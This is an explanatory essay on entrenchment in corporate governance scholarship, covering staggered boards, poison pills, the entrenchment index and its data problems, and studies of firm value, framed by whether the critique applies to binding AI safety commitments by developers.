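# Entrenchment in Corporate Governance Scholarship and Whether Its Critique Applies to Binding AI Safety Commitments

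## What entrenchment is and why scholars object to it

In corporate governance, the study of who controls companies and by what rules, entrenchment means making a person hard to remove from a position, or a rule hard to change, for those who would normally make that decision. The word is usually critical, and most scholars who use it have in mind directors and executives of US public companies who have made themselves hard to remove. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, use it for anything that gives incumbents, at least on paper, protection from removal or its consequences. Other scholars see the same arrangements as promises that investors and workers can rely on.

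The dispute over entrenchment is decades old and concerns takeovers, share prices and boardroom jobs. It is now relevant to AI because developers have published rules about when they will hold a system back, and some people want those rules to be hard to weaken. Whether the objection to entrenchment applies to these rules depends on exactly what scholars object to.

### Who decides what in a US company

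Shareholders elect a company's board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and sets the company's policies, which it can change at its next meeting. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) reports that the default law in every state puts all directors up for election at each annual shareholder meeting. So a dissatisfied majority can, in principle, replace the whole board within about a year.

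A company's charter and bylaws take precedence over its ordinary policies. The charter is the founding document, and amending it normally requires approval from both the board and the shareholders. The bylaws rank below the charter and cover such things as how meetings run. Shareholders can normally change them by majority vote without the board's agreement. Shareholders also vote on mergers. They can pass resolutions asking the board to do something, but the board may ignore these requests, which lawyers call "precatory".

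### How a hostile takeover works, and how a board stops one

A takeover is hostile when the buyer goes ahead despite the objections of the target's board. Suppose a company's shares trade at $60 and a bidder believes that better managers could make them worth $100. The bidder bypasses the board and offers shareholders $80 a share. If enough of them sell, the bidder gains a majority of the votes and elects new directors, who replace the managers. According to Econlib's encyclopedia entry on corporate control, the bidder profits when the new managers get results.

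A poison pill blocks a takeover by making it ruinous to buy more than a set stake in the company, usually 10 to 15 percent. Once a buyer passes that level, the other shareholders gain rights that dilute the buyer's stake. The board can adopt a pill without a shareholder vote, even after a bid has arrived, so Bebchuk and colleagues, in the 2009 study, describe even a company without a pill as having a "shadow pill" in reserve.

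But directors can cancel a pill whenever they want, so a bidder can run its own candidates for the board, who will cancel it if they win. Courts have let boards keep their pills partly because bidders have this option. Where all directors stand for election every year, the bidder can win control of the board in a single election.

A staggered board closes most of that route. Take a board of twelve, divided into three classes of four, with one class up for election each year:

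1. The bidder announces its offer. The board has a pill, or adopts one that week, and refuses to cancel it.
2. At the next annual meeting the bidder's candidates win all four open seats. Eight incumbents remain, and they keep the pill.
3. The bidder waits a year, while its financing and its price are exposed to whatever the markets do.
4. At the following meeting its candidates win four more seats. With eight of twelve, the new majority cancels the pill and the purchase can go ahead.

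The year's delay hinders a bidder, and the second election may hinder it more. At step 2 the bidder asks shareholders to vote for a buyer that cannot yet buy their shares and may have lost interest by step 4. If it promises to hold its price for the whole year, it takes the risk that the company will be worth less by then. In the 2002 paper, Bebchuk and colleagues argue that a staggered board protects managers better than guaranteed three-year terms, which Delaware law did not permit. Under fixed terms, a bidder could arrive shortly before the terms ended and face one vote, but a staggered board makes it wait at least a year whenever it arrives.

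Their evidence comes from hostile bids for US companies between 1996 and 2000. In that period, no hostile bidder won control through board elections against an "effective" staggered board, meaning one that a bidder could not bypass by, for example, enlarging the board and filling the new seats. For the average target, such a board raised the chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 percent and lowered the first bidder's chance of success from 34 to 14 percent. The remaining targets went to another buyer. Companies with this defence can therefore still be sold, but incumbents have most of the say over whether that happens.

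### The six provisions

Later studies often measure entrenchment with the entrenchment index, or E-index. Bebchuk and colleagues created the index, which gives a company one point for each of six provisions it has. The percentages below give the share of companies in their data that had each provision.

| Provision | What it does | 1990 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered board | Divides directors into classes, typically three, that come up for election in different years | 59.2% | 61.9% |
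| Limit on amending the bylaws | Prevents a simple majority of shareholders from changing the bylaws | 14.5% | 23.2% |
| Limit on amending the charter | Prevents a simple majority of shareholders from approving a change to the charter | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Supermajority for mergers | Requires more than a simple majority of shareholders to approve a merger | 39.0% | 32.3% |
| Poison pill | Dilutes an unwelcome buyer's stake, or otherwise makes the company unattractive to buy | 54.4% | 59.0% |
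| Golden parachute | Pays executives or directors who lose their posts after a change of control | 53.3% | 70.2% |

The first four weaken the shareholders' vote, which is their main power. In a Delaware case, *Chesapeake Corp. v. Marc P. Shore*, the court found that a rule requiring two-thirds of all outstanding shares to amend the bylaws made it practically impossible for outside shareholders to remove defences that managers had put there earlier. The takeover lawyers whom Bebchuk and colleagues interviewed regarded the merger and charter thresholds as a second line of defence, because insiders who hold a large block of shares can still obstruct a buyer after they have lost control of the board.

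Golden parachutes fit the definition of entrenchment less well. They keep nobody in office, and an executive with a large payment waiting may be readier to accept a good takeover offer. They count as entrenchment only because the definition includes protection from the consequences of removal. A manager who will be rich either way has less to fear from doing the job badly. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that these two effects work in opposite directions and treat which is larger as an empirical question. Companies with higher scores on the full index tend to have lower market values, though it is harder to establish what causes what.

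### The agency-cost argument

The theoretical objection to entrenchment joins two ideas. The first concerns how managers behave when they spend other people's money, and its standard source is Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They start from any arrangement in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, and hands over some decisions. Because the agent has its own interests, the principal spends money on watching and restraining it, and the agent may spend money on guarantees of good behaviour. Some decisions will still go against the principal, and this remaining damage is called the "residual loss". Agency costs are the sum of the principal's spending, the agent's spending and the residual loss.

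Their worked case is a founder who owns a whole company and sells part of it. While she owns everything, a dollar of company money spent on a grander office costs her a dollar. If she keeps 95 percent of the shares it costs her 95 cents, and if she keeps a fraction α it costs her α dollars. So she spends more on such things, and the value of the company falls from V\* to some lower figure V′. Buyers who see this coming will pay only (1 − α)V′ for their fraction. Her wealth after the sale is what they pay plus what her own shares are worth:

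(1 − α)V′ + αV′ = V′

The whole loss, V\* − V′, therefore falls on her. If a $100 million company will be worth $90 million once she has sold half, the buyers pay $45 million for that half, the half she keeps is worth $45 million, and she is $10 million poorer, less whatever the office is worth to her. That gives her a reason to offer guarantees before she sells. Offices are a convenient example, but Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict was probably over effort, since a manager with a small stake may not bother to look for profitable new ventures.

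There is no entrenchment in this model. Its outside shares carry no votes, and Jensen and Meckling left the right to hire and fire the manager to a future paper. Their argument explains why managers need discipline, but not why the threat of removal should provide it.

That reason is older and comes from a 1965 article by the legal scholar Henry Manne, reprinted as Manne (2009), *Mergers and the market for corporate control*. Manne treats control of a company as a valuable asset in its own right, which people buy and sell, and he thinks many mergers are purchases of control. The worse the managers, the further the share price falls below what it could be, and the more attractive the company becomes to someone who could run it better. Lehn (1999), in *Some Observations on Henry Manne's Contributions to Financial Economics*, quotes the passage and connects it to the wave of hostile bids in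 the 1980s. Small shareholders cannot supervise a chief executive, but on Manne's account they do not need to, because an outsider with money has a reason to do it for them.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel turned this into a rule for boards in *The Proper Role of a Target's Management in Responding to a Tender Offer* (1981). They argued that when a bid arrives, the target's managers should stay completely passive and leave the decision to the shareholders. Part of their reasoning was that easy takeovers give all managers, including the many who will never face a bid, a stronger incentive to serve their shareholders. If they are right, a takeover defence harms shareholders even when no one is bidding for the company.

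Critics of entrenchment argue that managers who own little of a company bear little of the cost of running it badly. But bad management lowers the share price, which attracts buyers, and the threat of a takeover disciplines managers. A staggered board combined with a poison pill removes that threat, and Bebchuk and colleagues expect "shirking, empire-building, and extraction of private benefits" to follow.

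This works only if share prices track the quality of management, which Manne called a fundamental premise. He answered the objection that most trading happens without reliable information by arguing that intelligence, not ignorance, decides share prices in the end. Lehn thought later research had borne out the basic intuition. Bidders also have to go after badly run companies in particular. As evidence that they do, Lehn reports that targets of hostile bids generally had low market values relative to their book values and had often wasted spare cash on poor projects.

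For the objection to hold, the threat of a takeover must also do more good than harm, which most opponents dispute. If the market undervalues projects that take years to pay off, fear of a bid will lead managers to drop them. A protected board might also hold out for a better price. Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon, in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, name Martin Lipton, the lawyer who invented the poison pill, as the most vigorous defender of a board's right to refuse a bid. Bebchuk and colleagues, who object to entrenchment, grant that protection could help in both ways and conclude only that harm from entrenchment is a defensible hypothesis that needs to be tested against the evidence.

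Critics of entrenchment also measure harm by what shareholders lose, a premise that mostly goes unstated, perhaps because nobody in the original debate had much reason to question it. Harm to people outside the company counts only to the extent that it affects the share price.

### Protecting people and protecting rules

The six provisions mainly protect the people who run a company. A staggered board entrenches control by making directors hard to replace, but it leaves them free to do as they like, including reversing last year's policy. Entrenching a policy means making a rule about what the company does hard to repeal, whoever runs it. For example, a mining company's charter might forbid it to dig in a certain forest and require 80 percent of the votes to delete that clause. If shareholders replaced the directors, or a bidder bought a majority of the shares, the new people in charge would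 still be bound by the clause.

The legal tools for entrenching directors and entrenching policies overlap more than the two ideas do. By the definition in the table, the mining company might well score a point on the E-index for its 80 percent rule, although the rule doesn't protect anyone's job. And as long as directors are hard to remove, they can protect a policy they believe in, even if the charter doesn't mention it.

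Who binds whom also matters. A board can adopt a poison pill without a shareholder vote. If a board makes a rule its successors cannot undo, it limits directors whom shareholders have not yet elected, and through them the shareholders. When shareholders vote for a charter amendment, they bind themselves and anyone who buys the shares later, though a later buyer can read the charter and offer less.

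Even a shareholder vote may amount to less consent than it appears to. Bebchuk and colleagues found in their staggered-board paper that most companies with staggered boards had adopted them before takeover law made a staggered board combined with a poison pill so strong a defence. Shareholders who had approved a staggered board before 1990 had a far stronger defence in the following decade than they could have foreseen, and by then they could not undo it on their own.

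An AI safety commitment, like the forest clause, is a rule about conduct. In it, a developer states when it will test, restrict, delay or halt an AI system. A company might say, for example, that it will not release a model capable of seriously helping someone build a biological weapon until particular safeguards are working. Unless someone has taken special steps to protect the rule, it is like any other company policy, and the people who adopted it can rewrite it. The argument for making that harder is that the people able to change the rule have the strongest reason to do so just when it would matter. A developer loses most from delay when its model is finished and a rival's is already on sale. Employees who joined because of the promise, or a competitor deciding whether to hold back as well, may therefore trust it less. But a rule written for this year's systems may be badly wrong for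 next year's, and someone has to be able to correct it.

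## The entrenchment index: six provisions and firm value

If protection makes managers worse at their jobs, companies with more of it should be worth less. To test this across a whole market, economists needed a record of which companies had which provisions. The Investor Responsibility Research Center (IRRC), a non-profit that no longer exists, kept one for institutional investors. Between 1990 and 2002 it published six volumes, each covering 1,400 to 1,800 companies that together made up more than 90 percent of the US stock market by value.

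In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003) used this record to give each company one point for each of 24 provisions it had. They called the total the Governance Index, now usually the G-index. A high score meant weak shareholder rights. They found that an investor who bought the tenth of companies with the lowest scores and bet against the tenth with the highest would have earned 8.5 percent a year more over the 1990s than the usual models of risk predict. Companies with high scores also had lower values, and the gap widened over the decade. In the 2001 working-paper version, one extra point was associated with a Tobin's Q 2.4 percentage points lower in 1990 and 8.9 points lower in 1999.

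Tobin's Q, the measure of firm value in most of this research, is the market value of a company's assets divided by their book value. Suppose a company's accounts show $1 billion of assets and $400 million of shareholders' equity, but its shares have a total market value of $900 million. Replacing the book value of the equity with its market value gives assets worth $1.5 billion, so Q is 1.5.

### Choosing six provisions out of 24

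The 24 provisions range from staggered boards and poison pills to promises to pay directors' legal bills and rules about surplus money in the pension plan. In the 2009 study, Bebchuk and colleagues suspected that a few of them accounted for the whole result. They picked candidates by looking at which provisions shareholders had voted against.

"What Matters in Corporate Governance?" selects provisions that drew at least 15 advisory resolutions, most of them successful, in the 2003 and 2004 annual-meeting seasons. Resolutions against staggered boards passed 91 percent of the time, those against poison pills 72 percent and those against golden parachutes 62 percent. Resolutions against supermajority rules passed every time. They targeted the thresholds for mergers, charter amendments and bylaw amendments together, which count as three provisions and bring the total to six. Shareholders filed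 no resolutions against 13 of the other 18 provisions. Only one of the 18 drew many resolutions, and 7 percent of those passed.

Bebchuk and colleagues then checked that the list was plausible through their own legal analysis and interviews with six prominent takeover lawyers, each from a different firm. This also gave them reasons to exclude some items, such as state antitakeover laws, which had mattered in the late 1980s but are of little use to a board that can rely on a poison pill.

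Using shareholder votes kept the researchers from simply choosing the provisions with the worst numbers. But the votes came at the end of the period under study, so an investor in 1990 would not have had this list. The choice was also not fully independent of the data, since Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge that shareholders could have learned from what had happened during the period.

### Scoring a company

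Calder Mills, an invented company, would score four out of six on the entrenchment index. It gets one point for each of four provisions: only a third of its directors stand for election each year, shareholders need two-thirds of the votes to change the bylaws, the board has a poison pill in place, and the two top executives will each collect three years' pay if they lose their jobs after a takeover. It gets no points for the other two provisions because charter amendments and mergers need only a simple majority. Between 15 and 18 percent of companies had a score of four. Calder also stops shareholders from calling special meetings, but this doesn't affect its score because Bebchuk and colleagues counted that provision and 17 others in a separate "other provisions" index, or O-index.

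The index gives every provision equal weight. Calder would lose one point for cancelling its pill, which the board could adopt again the following week, and one point for giving up its staggered board, which it could restore only with shareholder approval. Bebchuk and colleagues knew that some provisions deserve more weight than others and that combinations matter, but they kept equal weights for simplicity, as earlier builders of such indexes had.

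About half of all companies scored three or more. The share with a score of zero fell from 13 percent in 1990 to 7 percent in 2002, and so few companies scored six that the study groups them with those that scored five. A low score does not always mean that managers are vulnerable to a takeover. Of the 15 companies worth more than $100 billion in 2002, only one scored above three, but nobody had ever made a hostile bid for a company that large.

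### The link with firm value

The main analysis covers 1992 to 2002 and has 8,015 observations, each of them one company in one year. It leaves out real estate investment trusts and companies with two classes of voting shares, whose insiders may already be secure through their extra votes. In simplified form, the regression is:

log(Q) = a + b × E + c × O + controls + error

Q is Tobin's Q adjusted for industry, E is the entrenchment score, and O is the count of the other 18 provisions. The controls include size, age, profitability, debt, spending on research and equipment, and how many shares insiders own. The estimate of b is −0.044, so each extra point of entrenchment is associated with an adjusted Q about 4 percent lower. The estimate of c is slightly positive, at 0.010.

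Bebchuk and colleagues also estimated a separate figure for each score, to check whether firm value falls with each one-point increase. Each figure in the table compares companies at that score with companies at zero.

| E-index score | All companies, 1992–2002 | Changes within the same company | Score in 1990, value in 1998–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.092 | −0.056 | −0.036 (not significant) |
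| 2 | −0.146 | −0.065 | −0.075 |
| 3 | −0.155 | −0.077 | −0.054 |
| 4 | −0.206 | −0.104 | −0.092 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.282 | −0.107 | −0.078 |

In the figures for all companies, Calder's score of four is associated with an adjusted Q about 19 percent below that of a similar company with none of the six provisions. For scores of five or six, the gap is about 25 percent.

Such a comparison cannot show whether protection lowers value or whether weak companies seek protection. The table's other two columns are attempts to address this problem.

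The within-company figures come from firm fixed effects, a method that compares each company with itself as its score rises or falls. This removes the effect of anything permanent about the company, such as a bad location or a lasting culture of waste. The gaps in firm value shrink by a third or more but remain. About half of the largest gap appears between scores of zero and one, which is odd if each further provision adds protection. The method draws only on provisions that companies changed. They rarely changed staggered boards in these years, while golden parachutes and limits on bylaw amendments became more common. The fixed-effects result therefore provides little evidence about staggered boards, the strongest defence of the six.

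For the remaining column, the researchers compared each company's score in 1990 with its value in 1998 to 2002. A low value in 2000 cannot have caused a company to adopt a poison pill in 1989. But bad managers could have caused both the high score and the low value by adopting defences before 1990 and running the company poorly ever since, so the regression also controls for the company's value in 1990. Higher scores in 1990 were still associated with lower values a decade later, with a coefficient of −0.017 per point.

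This is the study's best evidence that protection comes before low value, but the comparison includes only companies that still existed in 1998. If buyers had already taken over badly run companies without defences, the unprotected ones left in the data would look good even if protection had not made any company worse. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that even if low value came first, entrenchment may be what allows a company to stay at a low value without being taken over.

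They also ran three versions of the regression for each year. All 33 estimates were negative, and 27 were statistically significant. In the main version, the link between the index and firm value was much stronger in 1998 and 1999, which were boom years for technology shares, than in any year from 1992 to 1997.

The researchers also tested each of the six provisions on its own in four ways, and each had a significant negative link with firm value. They ran the same four tests on each of the other 18, and 17 never showed a significant negative link. The exception, a rule that stops a buyer from using surplus pension money to fund the purchase, gave mixed results, and only 1 percent of companies had it in 2002. Because companies with one provision often have others, Bebchuk and colleagues do not rule out that some of the 18 do harm too. But they warn against ratings that just add more items.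 One shareholder advisory firm scored companies on 61 features and another on more than 600, and a company could raise its rating by making trivial changes while keeping its staggered board.

### Share returns and what the authors infer

A company's value is a level, while its return is how fast its shares gain or lose. To study returns, Bebchuk and colleagues imagined buying every company with a score of zero and betting against every company with a five or six. They then asked how much of the monthly profit known patterns in share prices could explain:

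Profit = a + b₁ × market + b₂ × value + b₃ × size + b₄ × momentum + error

The four factors account for the movement of the whole market and the extra returns historically earned by cheap shares, small companies and recent winners. The remaining return, a, is the abnormal return. From 1990 to 2003 it was 0.60 percent a month, or roughly 7 percent a year, with the same amount of money in each company, and 0.84 percent a month with more money in larger companies. The researchers then built 16 such portfolios from the other 18 provisions, and none produced a significant abnormal return.

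Bebchuk and colleagues caution readers not to make too much of these returns and put more weight on Tobin's Q. If investors already know that a provision does harm, the share price reflects the harm from the start, and later returns are normal. A provision that helps companies can even coincide with poor returns for a while if investors overrate it at first. They say the result doesn't prove that the market was inefficient or that the pattern would continue.

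Bebchuk and colleagues grew more cautious about causation between drafts. Their 2004 abstract offered "suggestive evidence that the entrenching provisions cause lower firm valuation". In the published article, they call the evidence consistent with such an effect and add that it "does not establish the direction of causation". They also report an objection from Lehn and two co-authors, who found that average scores were low in the early 1980s and concluded that entrenchment could not explain the low firm values of that time. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that companies' scores already varied a good deal around that average.

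### Errors in the data

All of this depends on the IRRC volumes, which summarise long legal documents. Larcker, Reiss and Xiao (2017), in *Corporate Governance Data and Measures Revisited*, compared them with SharkRepellent, a commercial database. Of the 1,324 companies that both sources covered for 2002, the sources differed on staggered boards for only 14. But SharkRepellent recorded a supermajority requirement for charter amendments at 789 companies where the IRRC recorded none.

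Larcker and colleagues then checked the IRRC's data against the companies' charters, bylaws and shareholder documents. For 1998, they found that the golden parachute entry was wrong for 18.5 percent of companies, while error rates for the other five provisions ran from 1.6 to 7.6 percent. Many of the parachute errors made a company appear to drop and readopt its parachutes from year to year when nothing had changed. These errors matter more than their number suggests because the fixed-effects result depends on such changes.

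Other differences come from definitions. Some charters require a supermajority only for amending certain clauses, which Larcker and colleagues call a "lock-in". Counting the lock-ins that protect staggered boards or merger thresholds, and correcting the plain errors, changes the charter entry for 29.1 percent of companies. Staggered boards and merger thresholds are common subjects for a lock-in, and both concern who controls the company. So the index contains almost no evidence about charters that lock in a policy, such as the mining company's forest clause.

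Correcting the errors weakened the link with returns. Larcker and colleagues repeated the 1990s portfolio test with the original data and a slightly different momentum factor, and found an abnormal return of 0.36 percent a month with equal weights and 0.89 percent with larger companies weighted more. Correcting the clear errors reduced these to 0.13 and 0.67 percent, and only the second was statistically significant. Changing the definitions as well reduced them to 0.05 and 0.15 percent, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. After all the changes, the link with Tobin's Q was no longer significant either, and it became positive with firm fixed effects.

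Plain mistakes explain only part of the decline in the original return result. One version of the result survived after those mistakes were removed, and the rest of the decline came from choices about what counts as a supermajority rule. Larcker and colleagues have good reasons for their choices, but a result that depends on such choices is weak evidence of how entrenchment affects firms.

Two later projects also found serious errors. *Cleaning Corporate Governance* (Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) draws on three decades of charters from thousands of public companies and reports an error rate above 80 percent in the G-index. Correcting the errors substantially weakened the link between good governance and high returns. The G-index totals 24 entries, so if each had an independent 5 percent chance of error, 71 percent of companies would have at least one mistake. The E-index has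 fewer entries, but *Consequences of Data Errors for the Validity of the E-index* (2021) found many errors in data from ISS, a shareholder advisory firm. Those errors made the index's negative link with firm value look substantially stronger than it was.

### The returns disappear

In *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns* (2013), Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang found that both indexes predicted returns from 1991 to 1999 but not from 2000 to 2008. They attribute both the association and its disappearance to investors gradually learning to tell well-governed companies from badly governed ones.

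Suppose that in 1991 investors paid $100 for a share that was worth only $80 given its entrenched managers. As they learned this, the share fell $20 behind the market. After that, its returns were normal, but its price stayed lower. The learning explanation therefore predicts that the gap in value will outlast the gap in returns. In an earlier version of the paper, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang reported that the negative link with Tobin's Q had persisted into the 2000s.

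Larcker and colleagues suspect the technology boom instead. Among companies in the IRRC volumes, those listed on Nasdaq, home to many technology firms, returned 0.80 percent a month more in the 1990s than those on the older exchanges, after adjustment for risk and with larger companies weighted more. That advantage also disappeared after 2000. Bebchuk and colleagues had partly answered this in 2009 by measuring each company against the median return in its industry, which left the abnormal returns about as large as before. That adjustment may still miss the few giant winners of a boom. The disappearance of the abnormal returns after 2000 fits both explanations, and they are hard to tell apart with only one such period to study.

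### What a point on the index measures

Even perfect data would not show whether a higher score means better protection. John Coates, a law professor and former partner at the firm credited with inventing the poison pill, argued in *Takeover Defenses in the Shadow of the Pill* (2000) that adopting a pill changes almost nothing, because nearly every company already has a "shadow pill", meaning that its board can adopt a pill after a bid arrives. If he is right, a company without a pill is about as safe from a hostile bid as a company with one, although their scores differ by a point.

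Coates was writing about an older kind of research, the event study, which measures how a company's share price moves when it announces a defence. A 1986 study of 245 pills found an average fall too small to distinguish from zero. In the earlier draft, *The Contestability of Corporate Control* (1999), Coates explained such weak results partly by what investors infer from an announcement. A board that adopts a pill may be revealing that it expects a bid, which is good news for shareholders, so the price change reflects both that news and any harm from the pill.

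Bebchuk and colleagues accept this point about share prices but defend counting the pill. Institutional investors dislike pills, so a board that keeps one presumably thinks it gets something in return. Lawyers interviewed for the paper said that a pill already in place stops a buyer from quickly building a large stake, spares the directors a decision in the middle of a fight, and signals to bidders that the board will not give in easily. The paper's example is News Corporation, whose managers rushed to adopt a pill after the investor John Malone unexpectedly increased his stake. The example also supports Coates's argument, since the board had no trouble adopting a pill once it wanted one.

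Klausner (2018), in *Empirical Studies of Corporate Law and Governance*, extends the criticism to most of the index. While a pill is in force it blocks a hostile purchase completely, so another defence can add something only if it makes the directors harder to vote out. On that test, three supermajority rules in the index do little:

- **Charter amendments.** These need the board's approval anyway. Shareholders cannot remove a staggered board from the charter by themselves, whether the threshold is 50 percent or 80.
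- **Mergers.** In a hostile takeover, this vote comes only after the buyer has acquired a majority of the shares. The old managers have already lost, and a minority that holds out gains them nothing.
- **Bylaw amendments.** A high threshold can matter, but only if insiders and their allies own enough shares to block a vote.

Klausner calls three of the six provisions irrelevant in the chapter's introduction, but later calls five "entirely or nearly irrelevant" as measures of entrenchment.

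A company's score on the index can be a poor guide to how well it is protected from a takeover. Calder Mills scores four, but its pill and staggered board alone give it nearly all the protection a company can get. A rival with only a staggered board would score one and be about as safe, since its board could adopt a pill overnight. A third company that elects all its directors every year but has a pill, golden parachutes, and supermajority rules for mergers and charter amendments would also score four, yet a bidder could win control of its board at a single annual meeting.

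The lawyers in the 2009 study had a higher opinion of the merger and charter thresholds. Klausner grants that a minority could in theory hold up a merger, but says this has never happened. His argument also deals mainly with hostile bids and does little to rebut the case against golden parachutes. Still, the objection is strong, because if most of the provisions do not protect anyone, something other than entrenchment must explain their link with low firm value.

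Poison pills may partly explain why higher index scores go with lower firm value. Klausner reports a finding by the legal scholar Emiliano Catan that companies tend to adopt pills after their value has fallen. Klausner also reports that Martijn Cremers and Allen Ferrell, one of the index's three creators, found that pills explain much of the index's negative link with value in data from 1978 to 2006. No other provision had a significant link with value among companies with a pill, and there was only weak evidence that the rest of the index went with lower value among companies without one. Together these findings suggest that companies in trouble adopt pills, which raises their scores. Bebchuk and colleagues had guessed in 2009 that companies adopted pills and golden parachutes at least partly because they were in trouble, but that this was not true of the provisions that restrict shareholders'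 votes.

Research on state laws supports the same conclusion. Many studies had found that state antitakeover statutes, some of which count towards the G-index, had wide-ranging effects. *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions* reran the standard analysis with newer statistical methods and found little evidence that the statutes consistently affect companies. One would expect this result if every board already has a stronger defence available.

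### Why researchers still use it

The index remained popular despite this. More than 75 papers had used it by 2009, and Harvard Law School (2015) counted more than 300 by May 2015. The original paper's entry on SSRN, an online archive of research papers, was still being revised in November 2025 and lists over 41,000 downloads. Klausner attributes the index's popularity to habit. He writes that journal referees routinely ask researchers to "control for governance with a governance index", and that researchers comply without asking what the number means.

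Black and Yurtoglu (2016), in *Corporate Governance Indices and Construct Validity*, call governance indexes imperfect but say that researchers lack good alternatives. Ferrell (2018), in *The Benefits and Costs of Indices in Empirical Corporate Governance Research*, lists concerns including measurement error, reverse causation and omitted variables, but maintains that indexes also have benefits. *The Promise and Peril of Corporate Governance Indices* concludes that governance indexes have no consistent relation to corporate performance.

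On this evidence, the E-index can support the claim that companies with many of these provisions tended to have low market values in the 1990s, though even that depends on how researchers code the data. It cannot show that protecting managers caused the low values. A better way to test that would be to study a provision that clearly makes directors harder to remove. Klausner, who dismisses most research on takeover defences, makes an exception for studies of staggered boards, which he calls "relatively well conceived and informative".

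## Do staggered boards lower firm value?

Of the six provisions in the entrenchment index, investors have fought hardest to abolish the staggered board. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2017) reports that 300 S&P 500 companies had staggered boards in 2000 and only 60 in 2013.

Bebchuk contributed to that decline by starting the Shareholder Rights Project at Harvard Law School. The project represented institutional investors who wanted companies to return to annual elections for all directors, a change that researchers call destaggering. Amihud and colleagues count 129 companies that the project targeted, 121 of which then destaggered. Lipton's law firm accused the project of adding to short-term pressure on companies. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor, and Daniel Gallagher, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that the project had broken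 securities law by omitting research that favoured staggered boards from its proposals.

### Lower value across companies

The research behind the campaign began with *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005), which used the IRRC volumes to compare companies with and without staggered boards between 1995 and 2002. It found that companies with staggered boards had a markedly lower Tobin's Q. Amihud and colleagues put the gap at roughly 17 percent, and Faleye (2007) found a similar gap of about 18 percentage points.

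A company can establish a staggered board in its charter or its bylaws, but shareholders acting alone can usually change only the bylaws. Bebchuk and Cohen found lower firm values mainly at companies with staggered boards in their charters. For companies with staggered boards in their bylaws, the difference was not statistically significant. This pattern fits the entrenchment explanation well, because a staggered board gives directors less lasting protection if shareholders can abolish it.

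The size of the gap is harder to believe. In 2008, Thomas Bates, David Becher and Michael Lemmon estimated that if staggered boards stopped deterring bids, the value of companies would rise by only 1.1 percent. Amihud and colleagues calculate that Bebchuk and Cohen's figure is six to sixteen times as large, and doubt that the difficulty of replacing bad managers can explain an effect of that size. The comparison is a little unfair, because Easterbrook and Fischel argue that the threat of a bid improves management even at companies that never receive one, and an estimate based on deterred bids would miss that. Still, a sixth of a company's value is a lot to attribute to a year's delay in replacing its board.

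Bebchuk and Cohen recognised that low firm value might precede a staggered board rather than result from it. Like the later E-index study, they tested whether protection in 1990 was associated with low value in later years. They reasoned that shareholders in the 1990s could not remove existing staggered boards and would not approve new ones, so a company's board structure did not reflect its current value. Companies with staggered boards still had lower values, but a weakness that dated from before 1990 could explain both the board and the low value, and Bebchuk and Cohen offered the test only as suggestive evidence.

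### How the same companies can give two answers

An omitted variable is something that affects both a company's choice of board and its value, but that the regression leaves out. It can reverse the apparent effect of a staggered board, as in this example with four invented companies:

| Company | Board in 1985 | Q in 1985 | Board in 1995 | Q in 1995 | Change in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Annual elections | 2.0 | Annual elections | 2.1 | +0.1 |
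| Birch | Annual elections | 1.8 | Annual elections | 1.9 | +0.1 |
| Cedar | Annual elections | 1.0 | Staggered | 1.3 | +0.3 |
| Dogwood | Annual elections | 1.2 | Staggered | 1.5 | +0.3 |

In 1985, when neither Cedar nor Dogwood had a staggered board, their average Q was 0.8 below that of the other two companies. After they staggered their boards, their average rose by 0.3, reaching 1.4 in 1995, while the other two companies' average rose by 0.1 to 2.0. Staggered boards were therefore associated with an increase of 0.2 relative to the other companies. A researcher who has data only for 1995 sees just the remaining gap of 0.6, which makes staggered boards appear to lower Q.

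Regressions with firm fixed effects, which the E-index study also used, make the second comparison by giving every company a constant of its own:

Q = company's constant + year's constant + b × staggered + controls + error

"Staggered" is 1 in years when the company has a staggered board and 0 otherwise. The company's constant accounts for its permanent characteristics, and the year's constant accounts for changes common to all companies. In the table, b is +0.2. A regression on the 1995 figures without the company constants would give −0.6.

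The method estimates b only from companies that change their boards, using the rest as a benchmark. The constants cannot account for anything else that changes at a company along with its board. If Cedar hired a talented chief executive in the year it staggered its board, the estimate of b would include her effect on the company's value. And if directors tend to seek protection when their company's shares are unusually cheap, some of the later gain may be a recovery that would have happened anyway.

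### Gains over time

Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017), in *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited*, applied this method to about 3,000 companies between 1978 and 2015. They needed the long period because many companies adopted staggered boards before 1990 and many dropped them after 2003, but hardly any did either in between.

From 1996 to 2015, the same company tended to have a higher Q when it had a staggered board, by an estimated 0.098, or about 6.5 percent for a company whose Q is 1.5. A second method compared a company's Q shortly before and soon after it adopted or dropped a staggered board. Adoption showed almost no effect after one year, but a gain of 0.07 after two years and 0.135 after three. Companies that dropped their staggered boards lost a similar amount.

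Cremers, Litov and Sepe explain the earlier result by reverse causation: companies with low values were more likely to adopt staggered boards. In a 2013 draft, *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited*, they first reproduced the finding that companies with staggered boards had lower values, with a coefficient of −0.041. When they controlled for the company's previous value, the coefficient shrank to −0.008 and was no longer significant. This doesn't establish reverse causation, because the control also removes some of the effect under study. If a board had been staggered for a decade, the company's previous value would already reflect any harm the staggered board had done.

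Their estimates of the gain changed between drafts. The fixed-effects estimate for 1978 to 2011 was 6.3 percent in the 2013 draft and 3.7 percent in the July 2014 draft. The published abstract also makes a weaker claim than a summary by Cremers and Sepe, which reports a significant positive effect of adopting a staggered board. In the abstract, the three researchers say only that they found no evidence of harm, and that value rose at companies engaged in innovation and at those where relationships with stakeholders mattered more, such as companies with a large customer or a strategic alliance.

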